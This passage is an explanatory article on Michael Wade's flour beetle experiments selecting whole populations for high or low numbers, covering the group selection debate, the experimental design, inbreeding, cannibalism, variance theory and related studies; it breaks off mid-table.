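# Michael Wade's flour beetle experiments on selection between populations

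## The question Wade asked and how he selected the beetles

In the 1970s the American biologist Michael Wade selectively bred whole populations of the red flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum*. He counted the adults in each container and started the next populations with beetles from the containers that had the most adults or, in a separate treatment, the fewest. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, a later paper that calls the experiment a classic, reports that after nine rounds the populations bred for high numbers averaged 178 adults and those bred for low numbers averaged 20. The beetles' own traits had changed, including how many eggs they laid and how readily they ate one another's young.

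Wade was testing whether natural selection can act on groups. Selection ordinarily acts within a population (also called a deme), which here means beetles living and breeding together in one container, apart from the others. Some individuals in it leave more offspring than others, and the heritable traits that helped them do so become more common. This is called selection within populations, or individual selection. Populations can also differ in how many new populations they start. Some die out without starting any, while others send out colonists, and the traits of the colonists' home populations spread through the species. This is called selection between populations, or group selection.

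The term "group selection" has caused trouble, partly because a group can succeed in two ways. In *Models of Group Selection*, Mayo and Gilinsky (1987) separate the average reproductive success of a group's members from the number of new groups it founds. In their example, members of a flying group of beetles might out-reproduce members of a flightless group on average, while the flightless group founds a hundred new groups and the flying group only ten. Mayo and Gilinsky argue that only differences in the founding of groups can amount to a causal process distinct from individual selection. Wade's experiment concerned founding in this sense.

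### Restraint for the good of the group

The dispute over selection between populations began in earnest in 1962, when the zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards published *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour*. He claimed that animals limit their own breeding so that the population does not exhaust its food. He thought territories, dominance ranks and mass gatherings existed partly to let animals gauge how crowded they were and breed accordingly. In this reasoning, as Sinervo explains in the university lecture notes *Levels of Selection* (1997), populations without restraint strip their resources and die out, while populations with it persist. If the restraint has a genetic basis, the argument goes, the difference in extinction rates will spread it, even if it harms the individuals who practise it.

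The weak point is that restrained animals raise fewer young, so an unrestrained animal can easily prosper among them. Suppose restrained parents raise two young, unrestrained parents raise four, and offspring breed as their parents did. If one animal in a hundred is unrestrained at the start, the unrestrained outnumber the rest after seven generations. *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, a Prosocial World essay series sympathetic to group selection, points out that Wynne-Edwards had noticed this problem. He thought selection between populations could still prevail.

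His critics attacked both the evidence and the mechanism. David Lack, an ornithologist, argued that restraint often benefits the individual. A bird that hatches more chicks than it can feed may raise fewer than one with a smaller clutch, so selection between groups isn't needed to explain a modest clutch. George Williams generalized this argument in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), saying that biologists should not invoke selection between groups where selection between individuals is enough. A herd of deer may run fast only because each deer in it does, and in that case the herd's speed is not an adaptation of the herd. Mayo and Gilinsky cite Williams for the same point about reproduction, that a difference in average rates between two groups is often just the sum of differences between their members.

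Williams thought selection between groups was possible but weak. The philosopher Sterelny gives the general objection in *Return of the group*, arguing that the assumptions group selection needs look very implausible once somebody states them. John Maynard Smith had already stated some in 1964, in a model of mice living in haystacks. A single fertilised female colonises each haystack, and her descendants breed there for several generations before all the mice disperse and mix. In any haystack with both timid and aggressive mice, the aggressive type takes over completely. Timid mice survive only where the founding pair carried no gene for aggression. Those haystacks send out more mice, but they have to be both common and very productive to make up for the loss of timid mice everywhere else.

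In the early 1970s other theorists, including Richard Levins and the pair Scott Boorman and Paul Levitt, modelled a species scattered over many small populations. In their models, a gene for self-sacrifice becomes rarer within each population but makes the population less likely to die out. The gene could spread through the species, but only under a narrow set of conditions. Wade's results later gave reason to doubt one step in the reasoning behind this conclusion.

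Selection needs variation, and populations vary less than individuals do. If a heritable trait has variance *V* among individual beetles, its average over *n* beetles drawn at random has variance *V*/*n*. The variance among populations founded by 16 beetles from a common stock would therefore be one sixteenth of the variance among individuals. Genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies that is faster in small populations, can increase the differences between populations over generations, but migration reduces them by mixing the populations. Selection also acts more often within populations than between them, because many generations of individuals usually pass before a population disappears.

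Later accounts list much the same requirements. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* names rare migration, small groups, close relatives within each group and complete extinction of the groups that fail, and adds that most biologists think this combination is too rare to matter. Lecture slides from the University of Utah call the verbal case against group selection "hand-waving" but note that detailed mathematical models reached the same conclusion. The slides also identify an unstated assumption in the case, that gene effects are additive, meaning that they sum regardless of which other genes or neighbours are present. The *V*/*n* calculation makes the same assumption, since it treats a population's character as the average of the characters its founders would have had anywhere.

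Nobody had tested that assumption on living populations. The critics had good reasons and consistent models, but someone still had to measure how much populations differ in a trait of the whole group and how faithfully they pass those differences on.

### A population in a jar of flour

Flour beetles suit the question unusually well. Wade had studied at the University of Chicago under Thomas Park, whose experiments in the 1940s and 1950s made two species of *Tribolium* compete in the same flour. One species nearly always drove the other extinct, but under some conditions the winner differed between replicates that had started alike and been kept in the same conditions. In *Causal Explanation in Laboratory Ecology*, Griesemer describes Park's work as the empirical base for the later experiments on group selection.

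The beetle is about four millimetres long and lives in the flour it eats. Pointer, Gage and Spurgin (2021), in *Tribolium beetles as a model system in evolution and ecology*, give roughly 3 days for the egg, 20 for the larva and 4 for the pupa, and about 30 days for the whole development at 30 °C. Using one kind of flour gives every population the same conditions, and the animals can be sieved out for counting. The beetles can fly but seldom try to in the laboratory, so the populations are easy to keep apart.

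The beetles also eat each other at the stages that cannot move away. Adults eat eggs and pupae, and larvae eat eggs. According to Pointer and colleagues, eating eggs gives the cannibal more nourishment, while eating pupae does more to limit the number of adults. Females cannibalize more than males. Cannibalism increases with crowding until the cannibals are full. Populations differ in how cannibalistic they are, and these differences can last for tens of generations.

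Crowding also affects numbers in other ways. The beetles secrete chemicals that build up in the flour, and females in such flour lay fewer eggs. Larvae grow more slowly among many other larvae and adults. The number of adults in a jar therefore depends on fecundity (the number of eggs a female lays in a given time), speed of development, and cannibalism, all of which are affected by the other beetles present. This makes the number of adults a trait of the population rather than of any single beetle.

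### The procedure

Wade described the experiment in *Group Selection among Laboratory Populations of Tribolium* (1976) and *An Experimental Study of Group Selection* (1977). It applied the logic of a breeding programme to groups instead of individuals. A breeder of fruit flies scores each fly for some trait and breeds from the highest or the lowest scorers. If the offspring shift in the chosen direction, the trait is heritable. As Prosocial World explains, the experimenter on groups scores each group as a whole and uses the best-scoring groups to start the next set.

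Wade set up 48 populations in each treatment, each with 16 adults. He let them breed for 37 days, which is enough time for about one generation, and then counted the adults in each population. An egg laid in the first week has time to become an adult before the count, but one laid on day 20 will still be a larva and won't be counted. Slow development can therefore lower a population's count even when the females lay plenty of eggs.

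After the count, Wade ranked the 48 populations in the high treatment (treatment A in his papers) by number of adults. Starting with the largest, he divided its adults into as many groups of 16 as possible, and each group founded a new population in fresh flour. He did the same with the next largest, and so on until he had 48 new populations. The populations further down the list left no descendants. In the low treatment (B), he started with the smallest population and worked up. He then began another 37-day period with the new populations.

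Wade took all 16 founders of each new population from one parent population, so he never blended the populations he had chosen. Within a population, he picked beetles without regard to individual traits such as size, fertility or cannibalism. Ordinary selection continued inside the containers, and any beetle that left more offspring than its neighbours contributed more to the next count and to the next set of founders.

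The experiment therefore needed control populations (C). Each control population supplied 16 adults for exactly one new population, regardless of its size, so there was no selection between populations. The controls still underwent selection within populations, drift, the repeated reduction to 16 founders, and any other effects of 37-day cycles in a jar. If the high or low populations diverged from the controls, the differences in founding were responsible. Comparing them with the starting stock could not have shown this, because the average size of the controls might also change from round to round.

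The random-extinction populations (D) are needed because choosing populations by size has two effects. It favours a certain size, and it also makes some populations die out while others found several successors, so the new populations descend from only a few of the old. That turnover alone could alter the beetles, or at least increase the differences between populations. In treatment D, populations died out and others replaced them at random. Comparing D with the controls therefore shows the effect of extinction and refounding alone, and comparing the high and low populations with D shows the added effect of choosing by size.

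The low treatment comes closest of the four to Wynne-Edwards's idea, because it favors populations that keep their numbers down. It also separates the two kinds of success that Mayo and Gilinsky distinguish. In the high treatment, the population that produces the most beetles founds the most populations, whereas in the low treatment the populations that produce the fewest beetles are the first to found new ones. A population in the low treatment can therefore fail to found any because its members bred so well.

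### A small example

For example, suppose a treatment has four populations, with 80, 50, 33 and 17 adults, and needs four new populations of 16 founders each. The 80 adults would make five groups of 16, the 50 would make three, the 33 would make two, and the 17 would make one.

| Adults in the parent population | New populations, high treatment | New populations, low treatment | New populations, control |
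|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 80 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 33 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 17 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average size of the parents, counted once for each new population | 80 | 33.25 | 45 |

Under high selection, the population of 80 founds all four new populations. Under low selection, the population of 17 can found only one and the population of 33 founds two, so the last comes from the population of 50, which is larger than average. In the random-extinction treatment, a draw might select the population of 50, which could found three new populations, and the population of 17, which could found one. The population of 80 would then be lost regardless of its size.

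The bottom row shows how strongly each treatment selects. The four populations average 45 adults. The parent populations average 35 adults above that under high selection and 11.75 below it under low selection, so selection is about three times as strong upward as downward. The change in the next set of populations depends on population heritability, the share of the differences between populations that is passed on to their offspring populations. If that share were one half, and nothing else affected population size, the high populations would gain 17.5 adults in one round and the low populations would lose about 6.

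The rule itself makes selection lopsided, because larger populations supply more founders. Four populations of 200 adults can fill all 48 places, since each makes twelve groups of 16, and the other 44 populations die out. If the populations had 100 adults each, it would take eight. Selection for low numbers also weakens as it succeeds. A population of 16 to 31 adults can found only one new population, so once all 48 are in that range, each founds exactly one, and the low treatment is the same as the control for that round. An average of 20 adults is well inside this range. The high and low populations therefore did not face equal pressure in opposite directions, and a larger response to selection for high numbers would not by itself mean that beetles evolve more easily toward crowding than toward sparseness.

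## How far the populations diverged and what changed in the beetles

Wade reported in 1976 that the populations responded to selection within three or four generations, and that selected populations at times differed from the controls by more than 200%. After nine rounds, the high populations averaged 178 adults, the low ones 20, and the controls about 50.

A difference above 200% must come from the high populations, because no population can be more than 100% smaller than another. At the end, the high populations had about three and a half times as many adults as the controls, and the low populations had 60% fewer than the controls. The rule for founding new populations selected more strongly for high numbers than for low numbers, so some imbalance was likely from the start.

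The high populations still finished a little below the starting level, though. The control populations averaged over 200 adults at the beginning and fell by roughly three quarters in nine rounds, or about 14% per round, so selection for high numbers mostly prevented a decline. The low populations lost about 180 adults, but the controls lost about 150 with no selection between populations. Comparing the beetles only with the starting stock would therefore make upward selection look like a failure and greatly exaggerate the effect of downward selection.

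In later work, upward selection also worked under fewer conditions than downward selection. Wade and David McCauley repeated the selection in 1980 with populations of different founding sizes. Baer, Travis and Higgins (2000) re-examined those data in *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish*. They found that selection for high numbers had worked when 6 or 12 beetles founded each population, but had no effect with 24 or 48 founders. Selection for low numbers worked at the larger sizes too. After one round, about 70% of the difference that the experimenters selected for reappeared in the next populations when there were 24 founders, and all of it when there were 48.

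### Why the controls shrank

Wade attributed the decline of the controls to selection within populations. A beetle that eats an egg gets a meal and removes a rival's offspring, so cannibalism can spread through a jar even though the jar then produces fewer beetles. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* describes the high treatment as a conflict between what helps a cannibal and what helps its population.

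Selection inside a jar can also act on the speed of development. According to *Directional versus Stabilizing Selection for Developmental Time in Natural and Laboratory Populations*, larvae in dense cultures of beetles of similar age eat the first individuals to become immobile pupae. If this happened in Wade's jars, it would have favoured slower development and so fewer adults by day 37. But a beetle that was still a larva on day 37 could not become a founder, which would have favoured faster development. It's hard to say in advance which effect would be stronger.

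Inbreeding is the main rival explanation. When a few beetles found each population, their descendants soon have little choice but to mate with relatives, and more of the offspring inherit two copies of the same harmful gene. The standard measure is the inbreeding coefficient *F*, the probability that an individual's two copies of a gene both descend from a single copy in the starting stock. With *N* breeding adults in each generation, half of each sex, it is approximately

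*F* = 1 − (1 − 1/(2*N*))^*t*

after *t* generations. With 16 founders and nine generations, *F* comes to about 0.25, the same as for the offspring of a brother and sister from an outbred stock. Beetles differ in how many young they leave, so the effective number of parents was probably below 16. If it was 8, *F* would be about 0.44.

This much inbreeding could remove three quarters of the adults if each rise of 0.1 in *F* cut their number by a large enough proportion. Assuming that proportion is constant, it would have to be about 43% if *F* reached 0.25, or about 27% if it reached 0.44. These are large reductions, but they are conceivable because the number of adults depends on egg-laying, hatching and survival, and moderate losses at each stage multiply.

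Inbreeding can't be ruled out, even though the high populations kept most of their numbers while *F* rose at about the same rate in every treatment, since all had the same founding number. Chance partly determines which harmful genes become common in a small population. By founding new populations from the largest ones, Wade would have kept the lucky lines and discarded the sickly ones in the high treatment, but he didn't select among the controls this way.

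Baer and colleagues cite Wade's later study with McCauley (1980) as showing that inbreeding depression, the loss of health and fertility that comes from mating among relatives, caused the general drop in numbers in the *Tribolium* experiments. Selection within populations may also have contributed. Wade had inferred that this selection was strong because the controls declined, but inbreeding would also produce such a decline, so the decline is weak evidence of strong selection.

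The answer affects how to interpret the high treatment's results. If selection within the jars was reducing population size, then selection between populations counteracted it for nine rounds. If inbreeding was responsible, the high treatment mainly removed unhealthy lines, which is a real but less surprising response.

### Were the low populations merely sickly?

Both the low populations and the controls were inbred, so inbreeding alone cannot explain the gap between them. But it might have supplied the variation between populations that selection acted on. An experimenter who always breeds from the smallest populations may be picking the ones in which the most harmful genes have become common, in which case the low populations would be small because their beetles were unhealthy.

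Crossing small populations with each other can test why they are small. If each has accumulated its own harmful genes, mixing several of them should restore their numbers, because a working copy of a gene from one will usually mask a damaged copy from another. If they share genes that keep numbers down in some other way, mixing should have little effect on their numbers.

Bashey and Lively (2009), in *Group Selection on Population Size Affects Life-History Patterns in the Entomopathogenic Nematode*, ran this test in an experiment modelled on Wade's. They used microscopic worms that infect a caterpillar, breed inside it and leave the carcass to find new hosts. They infected each caterpillar with about 15 worms and counted the worms that came out. In each line, they then infected the next 20 caterpillars with worms from the host that had produced the most, in the high lines, or the fewest,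 in the low lines. The high and low lines diverged in one of three experiments. In the seventh round of that experiment, they mixed the five low lines with each other and the five high lines with each other, expecting worm production to rise more in the low mixture if inbreeding had caused the difference. They concluded that the effects of inbreeding were small, even though only about half of the 15 worms would have survived to breed.

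That result makes inbreeding less worrying as a general objection to the method, but it cannot settle the matter for flour beetles, which may carry more harmful genes or different ones.

Baer and colleagues tried to prevent inbreeding from the start. They selected for high or low numbers in tanks of the least killifish, a small fish that bears live young. Each line had four tanks. Every six weeks they kept the two tanks with the most fish in the high lines and the two with the fewest in the low lines, then mixed the fish from those two tanks and restocked all four. After six rounds, the high and low lines did not differ. They wrote that reduced inbreeding may be one reason the fish numbers did not fall as the beetle numbers had. They thought it more likely that the fish lacked the kind of heritable interactions, chiefly cannibalism, that determine the size of a beetle population.

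### What Wade measured in the beetles

To learn why the populations differed in their number of adults, Wade ran separate tests of traits that could affect it. These covered fecundity, development time, body weight and several forms of cannibalism, including adults and larvae eating eggs and adults eating pupae. In 1976 he concluded that changes in these traits accounted for part of the difference between treatments.

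As expected, the high populations did better than the controls on every trait that should raise the number of adults, except that their larvae ate no fewer eggs. The low populations were puzzling because, when Wade averaged them together, they matched or beat the controls on every trait yet contained far fewer adults.

In Wade's table, adults from the low populations, taken together, ate fewer of the young than control adults did, and about as few as adults from the high populations. Some readers have taken "surpassed the controls" to mean the opposite, that the low populations ate more of their young on average. But Wade called the outcome an "unexpected result", which fits only the lower cannibalism shown in his table, since high cannibalism in small populations would not have been surprising.

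| Trait | High populations, averaged, against controls | Low populations, averaged, against controls | Some single low populations, against controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fecundity | Higher | As high or higher | Lower |
| Development | Faster | As fast or faster | Slower |
| Cannibalism | Lower, except by larvae on eggs | As low or lower | Higher |

Wade examined the low populations one at a time and found that they differed among themselves (last column). Some were more cannibalistic than the controls, others took longer to develop, and others laid fewer eggs. Five of the nine traits he assayed varied significantly among the low populations, at a threshold of 0.025. If the populations had been alike, about 0.2 of the nine tests would have passed that threshold by chance, on average.

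An average can hide this because the traits multiply. The number of adults is roughly the number of eggs, times the share that escape cannibalism, times the share of those that mature in time. Doing badly at just one of the three is enough to make a population small. The invented figures below show how three small populations can have a better average than a control on every trait.

| Population | Eggs laid | Share that escape cannibalism | Share of those adult by day 37 | Adults counted |
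|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Control | 250 | 50% | 40% | 50 |
| Low, cannibalistic | 500 | 5% | 80% | 20 |
| Low, slow to develop | 500 | 80% | 5% | 20 |
| Low, few eggs | 50 | 80% | 50% | 20 |
| Average of the three low populations | 350 | 55% | 45% | 20 |

A population with the average value of every trait would produce about 87 adults, well above the control, but no population in the example has those values. Each of the three has its own bottleneck, and averaging each trait combines one population's poor score with the good scores of the other two.

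Slow development as a route to low numbers has a parallel in Bashey and Lively's worms. In the early rounds, three quarters of the hosts had worms emerging by day 11 after infection. By the third round the low lines had fallen behind, and only half of their hosts had worms emerging by day 12. The worms in the low lines were also larger. When an experimenter counts on a fixed day, selection for low numbers can favour slower development.

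### How much of the response was cannibalism?

Wade followed the assays with a longer study of the high and low populations, *The Primary Characters of Tribolium Populations* (1979). Baer and colleagues cite it, along with another 1980 paper by McCauley and Wade, as evidence that population size in *Tribolium* evolved through changes in egg cannibalism by larvae. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures* gives a similar summary, with less cannibalism in the high populations and more in the low ones.

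These accounts don't fit well with the 1976 averages. Larval egg-eating was the one trait in which the high populations had no advantage over the controls, and the pooled low populations were no more cannibalistic than the controls. Part of the mismatch may come from summarizing a varied result in one sentence, since some of the low populations in the 1976 data did become more cannibalistic.

Other experiments leave little doubt that cannibalism can change numbers on this scale. In *Effects of flour conditioning on cannibalism of T. castaneum eggs and pupae*, larvae ate 12 eggs over four days, adult females ate seven and adult males ate two. Females ate fewer eggs in flour that beetles had fouled, but larvae ate as many as in clean flour. Larvae may therefore control how many eggs survive in a crowded jar.

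The best causal evidence comes from a related species, the confused flour beetle. *Sublethal Exposure to Diatomaceous Earth Increases Net Fecundity of Flour Beetles* reports the effects of mixing a mineral powder into the flour at doses too low to kill the beetles. The females laid fewer eggs, but the populations still grew larger, mainly because the females also ate fewer of them.

The tendency to cannibalism is also heritable. In *Physiological Bases of Genetic Differences in Cannibalism Behavior of the Confused Flour Beetle*, Giray, Luyten and colleagues (2001) studied strains of this beetle that had kept high or low rates of cannibalism for more than twenty years without selection. The strains had come from inbreeding, which suggests how Wade's low populations could have ended up so different from one another. Chance in small populations can make one line cannibalistic and another slow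 to develop or infertile, and selection for low numbers then keeps whichever lines have few adults.

In the low treatment, a cannibal could out-reproduce its neighbours and also keep its population small enough for Wade to choose. A female that laid few eggs had no such advantage over the others in her jar. Some low populations still became small through low fecundity, and these are the more interesting cases because cannibalism could reasonably have been expected in every low population.

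### A retelling and its lesson

Many people outside biology know the experiment from *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The essay treats the experiment as refuting the hopeful theory, held by Wynne-Edwards and others, that selection between populations would produce animals that limit their own breeding. When Wade imposed such selection artificially, according to Yudkowsky, "the adults adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae".

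The essay is right that cannibalism increased in some low populations, but it presents this as the whole result and leaves out the populations that developed slowly and those that laid fewer eggs. Its flat denial that the insects restrained their breeding is also too simple, because females in some jars did lay fewer eggs. It is doubtful that this counts as restraint in Wynne-Edwards's sense, since a female may lay few eggs simply because she is unhealthy.

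The detail about females appears to be a mistake. Readers who checked the 1976 paper that Yudkowsky cites found nothing to support it. Wade recorded the sex ratio among pupae that had survived cannibalism by adults. If some populations had evolved a preference for eating females, their sex ratios should have differed from those of the others, and these readers saw no sign of that. The idea also isn't especially plausible as a prediction, because eating a daughter lowers the count at day 37 by one, the same as eating a son. Eating daughters would reduce numbers further only in the next round, if the 16 founders then included fewer females to lay eggs.

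Yudkowsky's larger point is about how people predict what selection will produce. He argues that the early group selectionists began with an outcome they found beautiful, looked for a mechanism to produce it, and never asked what else that mechanism might favour. He writes that if they had been trying neutrally to predict the effect of selecting for small populations, they would have thought of eating other animals' young long before restraint. He recommends evolutionary biology as training for thinking about other processes that resemble minds but work differently from human minds.

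Wade selected populations by their number of adult beetles, and his procedure did not specify how a population should reach that number. Eating eggs and maturing late met the criterion for low numbers equally well. Someone who expected only restraint for the good of the group would have missed both.

Wade found the averages puzzling until he separated the populations, which weakens Yudkowsky's claim that the result is "massively obvious in retrospect." Someone who confidently predicted cannibalism would have been right about some jars and wrong about others, because the outcome also depended on which heritable differences each small population happened to have.

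## Why selection between populations worked so well

Breeders predict the result of a round of selection by multiplying two numbers, and the earlier example with four populations used the same calculation:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

*R* is the response, *h*² is population heritability and *S* is the strength of selection. The square is only a convention. To estimate *h*², researchers plot the size of each new population against the size of its parent population and take the slope of the fitted line. When beetles from several populations start a new one, *Populational heritability* (2000) describes using a weighted average of the parent populations' sizes.

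Both *S* and *h*² depend on differences between populations. If all 48 jars held the same number of adults, nobody could select among them and *S* would be zero. *h*² would be zero if the jars differed only through accidents, such as a few females dying early.

Experiments have mostly contradicted the critics of selection between populations, who expected heritable differences between populations to be too small to matter. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, lists a dozen laboratory studies, including Wade's, and reports a significant response to selection between groups in every one. The responses were also larger than people expected from the classical models, though Goodnight, a former student of Wade's, admits that it is hard to say exactly what response they should have expected.

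### How small founding groups make populations differ

The inbreeding coefficient *F* also measures how far isolated populations have drifted apart. Suppose a gene has two versions, and each copy of the first adds an amount *a* to some trait. If that version has frequency *p* in the starting stock, the gene contributes a variance of *V* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*² among individuals. In isolated populations the frequency drifts up in some and down in others, and its variance across populations becomes *p*(1 − *p*)*F*. A beetle carries two copies of the gene, so a population's average for the trait changes by 2*a* times the change in frequency. The variance of the population averages is therefore 4*a*²*p*(1 − *p*)*F*, which equals 2*FV*. Drift also reduces the variance within each population, to (1 − *F*)*V* on average.

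By the formula given earlier, *F* is 1/32 after one generation with 16 founders, so the variance between populations is *V*/16. The critics based their case on this small figure, but differences between populations accumulate over generations. After nine generations, *F* is about 0.25, and the variance is about half of *V* between populations and three quarters of *V* within them. About 40% of the genetic variance is then between populations, and selection within them has a quarter less variance to act on than it had at the start.

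| Founders of each population | Share of variance between populations after 1 generation | After 9 generations |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 15% | 70% |
| 12 | 8% | 48% |
| 16 | 6% | 40% |
| 24 | 4% | 29% |
| 48 | 2% | 17% |

These figures assume additive effects, a large starting stock that mates at random, and no selection, mutation or migration. They also assume that every founder has the same chance of leaving offspring and that each line stays separate from the rest. Wade's control populations come closest to meeting these assumptions, because each founded exactly one successor. In the other treatments, many jars shared a recent ancestor and so had less time to drift apart.

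In *Effective population size*, Wade (1980) later checked the assumption about equal chances by placing a single beetle of normal colour among black ones, or a single black one among normal ones, so that he could identify its offspring by colour. He measured how much that beetle's share of the next generation varied across ten vials of each kind. With 16 adults in a vial, the effective number of parents was about 15 (94% of the count) when estimated from black beetles and about 12 (77%) when estimated from normal ones. These numbers put *F* after nine generations at 0.26 to 0.31, below the 0.44 that an effective number of 8 would give, and raise the share of variance between populations to roughly 42–47%.

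So even a simple additive trait would have given Wade plenty of variation between populations to select on by the end. The early response is harder to explain this way. The selected populations had responded within three or four generations, when the same calculation with 16 founders gives only 17% to 21% of the variance as lying between populations. Strong selection could make up for some of that, and the rule for founding new populations was severe in the high treatment, but something else may also have been making the populations differ.

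### What random extinction did to the variance

The random-extinction populations let Wade measure heritable differences with no selection for size. When one population founds several new ones, the variance in adult numbers has two parts: the variance among jars that share a parent, and the variance between groups with different parents. If one parent's two successors hold 20 and 24 adults and another's hold 60 and 64, the variance within each pair is 4 and the variance between the pairs' averages is 400. Knowing a jar's parent would then be enough to predict its size quite well.

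Wade reported in 1976 that random extinction and refounding had moved a large portion of the total variance into the part that selection between populations can use. The control populations could not have shown this because each had only one successor, so there were no sister jars to compare.

Theory had not guaranteed the result. Slatkin (1977), in *Gene Flow and Genetic Drift in a Species*, found that local extinctions have two opposite effects on the differences between populations. Refounding a population from a few individuals adds another round of chance sampling, which makes populations differ more, but it also spreads genes from the surviving populations to new places, which makes populations more alike.

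Extinction and refounding can increase or decrease the variation between populations, depending partly on where the founders come from. Slatkin compared two extremes. In a propagule pool, all the founders of a new population come from one parent population, as in Wade's jars. In a migrant pool, they come from a mixture of individuals from all the populations. For many populations of 100 breeding adults, each taking 2% of its genes every generation from an unchanging outside source, Slatkin's equations give a variance in gene frequency between populations of 11% of its maximum if none die out. The variance is at its maximum when every population has kept only one version of the gene. If a fifth of the populations die out each generation and 16 individuals refound each one, the variance rises to 22% of the maximum with a propagule pool but drops to 4% with a migrant pool.

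In Slatkin's other model, migrants come from the other populations instead of an outside source, and extinctions always reduce the differences between populations in the long run. Wade's jars also received no beetles from outside, and if he had continued long enough, all 48 random-extinction populations would have descended from a single jar. But Slatkin's figures describe populations at a steady state, and nine rounds are too few to reach one.

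The resemblance between sister jars may not be entirely genetic. Goodnight lists shared diseases and symbionts among the things that can make groups differ, and a parasite carried by the 16 founders could have kept a small population's descendant populations small.

### Two assumptions in the earlier models

In a 1978 review of group selection models, Wade gave several reasons why the modellers had been so pessimistic. Goodnight singles out two of these reasons. The modellers had assumed migrant pools, and nearly all had assumed additive effects.

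The older work often makes the first assumption. Slatkin notes that most previous analyses, including Levins's, used a migrant pool, and in Maynard Smith's haystack model the mice all mix before they colonise new haystacks. Mixing erases any differences the populations have built up, so the variance among groups starts each generation at *V*/*n*, the value for a random draw.

The second assumption matters because the number of adults in a jar depends on how the beetles treat one another. An invented example shows how the two assumptions work together. Suppose two kinds of beetle, X and Y, breed true. A jar of only X or only Y produces 100 adults, but in a jar with equal numbers of both, the two kinds interfere with each other and produce 60. X and Y do equally badly in the mixed jar, so selection within that population favours neither. An experimenter who wants large populations picks a jar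 of X and a jar of Y. With a propagule pool, each of the next jars holds only X or only Y, and they average 100 adults. With a migrant pool, the founders of each jar are half X and half Y, and the next jars produce 60.

Wade suggested in the review that selection between populations would be especially effective in such cases if it used a propagule pool, and that individual selection would be ineffective. A beetle passes on its own genes but not its neighbours', so its offspring mostly don't inherit success that depended on those neighbours. When sixteen beetles from one jar found a new population, they bring a sample of the whole group's genes. Goodnight (1989), in *Population differentiation and the correlation among traits at the population level*, explains that interactions among individuals count only as environmental variation at the individual level but become heritable at the group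 level. That study found heritable differences between populations in both size and emigration rate in each of two species of flour beetle.

Interactions between genes within a single beetle, known as epistasis, can also add to the differences between populations. Goodnight's 2005 review shows that this contribution grows slowly at first and then faster than *F*. In standard theory, the simplest kind of epistasis contributes 4*F*² times the epistatic variance in the starting stock, while additive effects contribute 2*F* times the additive variance. The two multipliers are equal when *F* reaches 0.5. Wade's beetles were still well below that after nine rounds, so epistasis is a poor explanation for the quick early response unless the starting stock had a lot of epistatic variance.

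Selection on individuals can even backfire when a trait depends on interactions. *Experimental studies of group selection* reports that breeding from individual plants with a large leaf area produced plants with smaller leaves, and that breeding from individual beetles with a strong tendency to emigrate produced lines that emigrated less. In the plant experiment, carried out in 1985, Goodnight grew the small weed *Arabidopsis* in populations of 16 and bred from the eight plants in each with the most leaf area. This result could happen if the largest plants grow large by stunting their neighbours, because their offspring then grow up surrounded by plants that do the same.

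Interactions can also make groups differ when random sampling of their founders produces almost no differences. The biologist David Sloan Wilson describes an extreme case in the Prosocial World essays. He and William Swenson sterilised the soil in a set of flowerpots and added six grams of live soil to each, all from one thoroughly blended batch. Each dose contained many millions of microbes, so the pots started out nearly identical, yet some grew a mat of algae and others did not. Swenson and Wilson seeded the next pots with soil from under the largest *Arabidopsis* plants in one set of lines and from under the smallest in another, and the two sets diverged over the rounds. Wilson is a committed advocate of group selection, but the experiment is reasonable evidence that groups can differ even when each starts with a large number of founders.

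### Changing the number, the mixing and the kinship of the founders

If heritable differences between populations explain the response to selection, changing how populations form should change that response. In 1980, Wade and McCauley varied the number of founders and randomly cut each population back to its original number every generation.

Upward selection worked only with the smaller founding numbers, as expected from the table above. Under downward selection, however, populations with 48 founders passed on more of the selected difference than those with 24. This is consistent with the table, which shows how much of the variance lies between populations, not how faithfully they pass on their differences. Populations with many founders may differ little but still pass on most of that difference, because one infertile female matters less among 48 beetles than among 6. The estimates of transmission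 are also rough because they come from a single round, and the perfect transmission with 48 founders was probably partly luck.

Migration should work against selection between populations even if every new population comes from a single parent population. In Slatkin's equations without extinctions, *F* for populations of 16 breeding adults can rise to at most about 0.21 if one of the 16 is a migrant in each generation, and about 0.07 if four are. For an additive trait, this limits the share of variance between populations to about 35% and 13%, respectively. In an experiment published in 1982, Wade studied the effect of migration on differences in population size. Goodnight includes it among the studies in which selection between groups had a significant effect. Migration can also be the means of selection, as in a 1991 experiment by Wade and Goodnight in which some populations sent out more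 migrants than others.

Kinship also changes the balance. In another experiment from 1980, Wade gave cannibalistic flour beetles either related or unrelated eggs to eat. Cannibalism soon evolved to lower levels in the populations given related eggs. The beetles would not have needed to recognise their kin. A beetle that eats a relative's egg often destroys copies of its own genes, including any that made it a cannibal, so families of cannibals lose many of their own young.

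Muir and colleagues made a more recent comparison in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*. They housed quail either with relatives or in random groups and selected for weight and survival in both. The gain in weight was ten times as large in the groups of relatives, and 6.6% of those birds died, compared with 8.5% in the random groups. Groups of relatives differ more from one another than random groups do, so selection between groups had more variation to act on.

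### Taking a community apart

None of these experiments shows directly that interactions were part of what the populations inherited. This is hard to test in a jar with a single species, because the beetles that affect one another's numbers all belong to one interbreeding population. In two 1990 papers, Goodnight avoided this problem by selecting communities of two species, *Tribolium castaneum* and its relative *Tribolium confusum*, which an experimenter can separate afterwards.

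Goodnight measured four traits in each community, the population size and emigration rate of each of the two species. In each treatment he selected communities for a high or low value of one trait, such as a large *T. confusum* population. He ran two replicates of each of the eight treatments, and the communities responded to selection.

He then tested the selected lines in three ways. First he measured the intact communities. Next he separated the two species and measured each alone. Finally he paired each selected species with a strain of the other species that had never been through the selection. This last arrangement restored the community's ecology, with the same starting number of beetles of both species, but the two strains had no shared history.

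| Test | Population size, lines selected up against lines selected down | Emigration rate, lines selected up against lines selected down |
|---|---|---|
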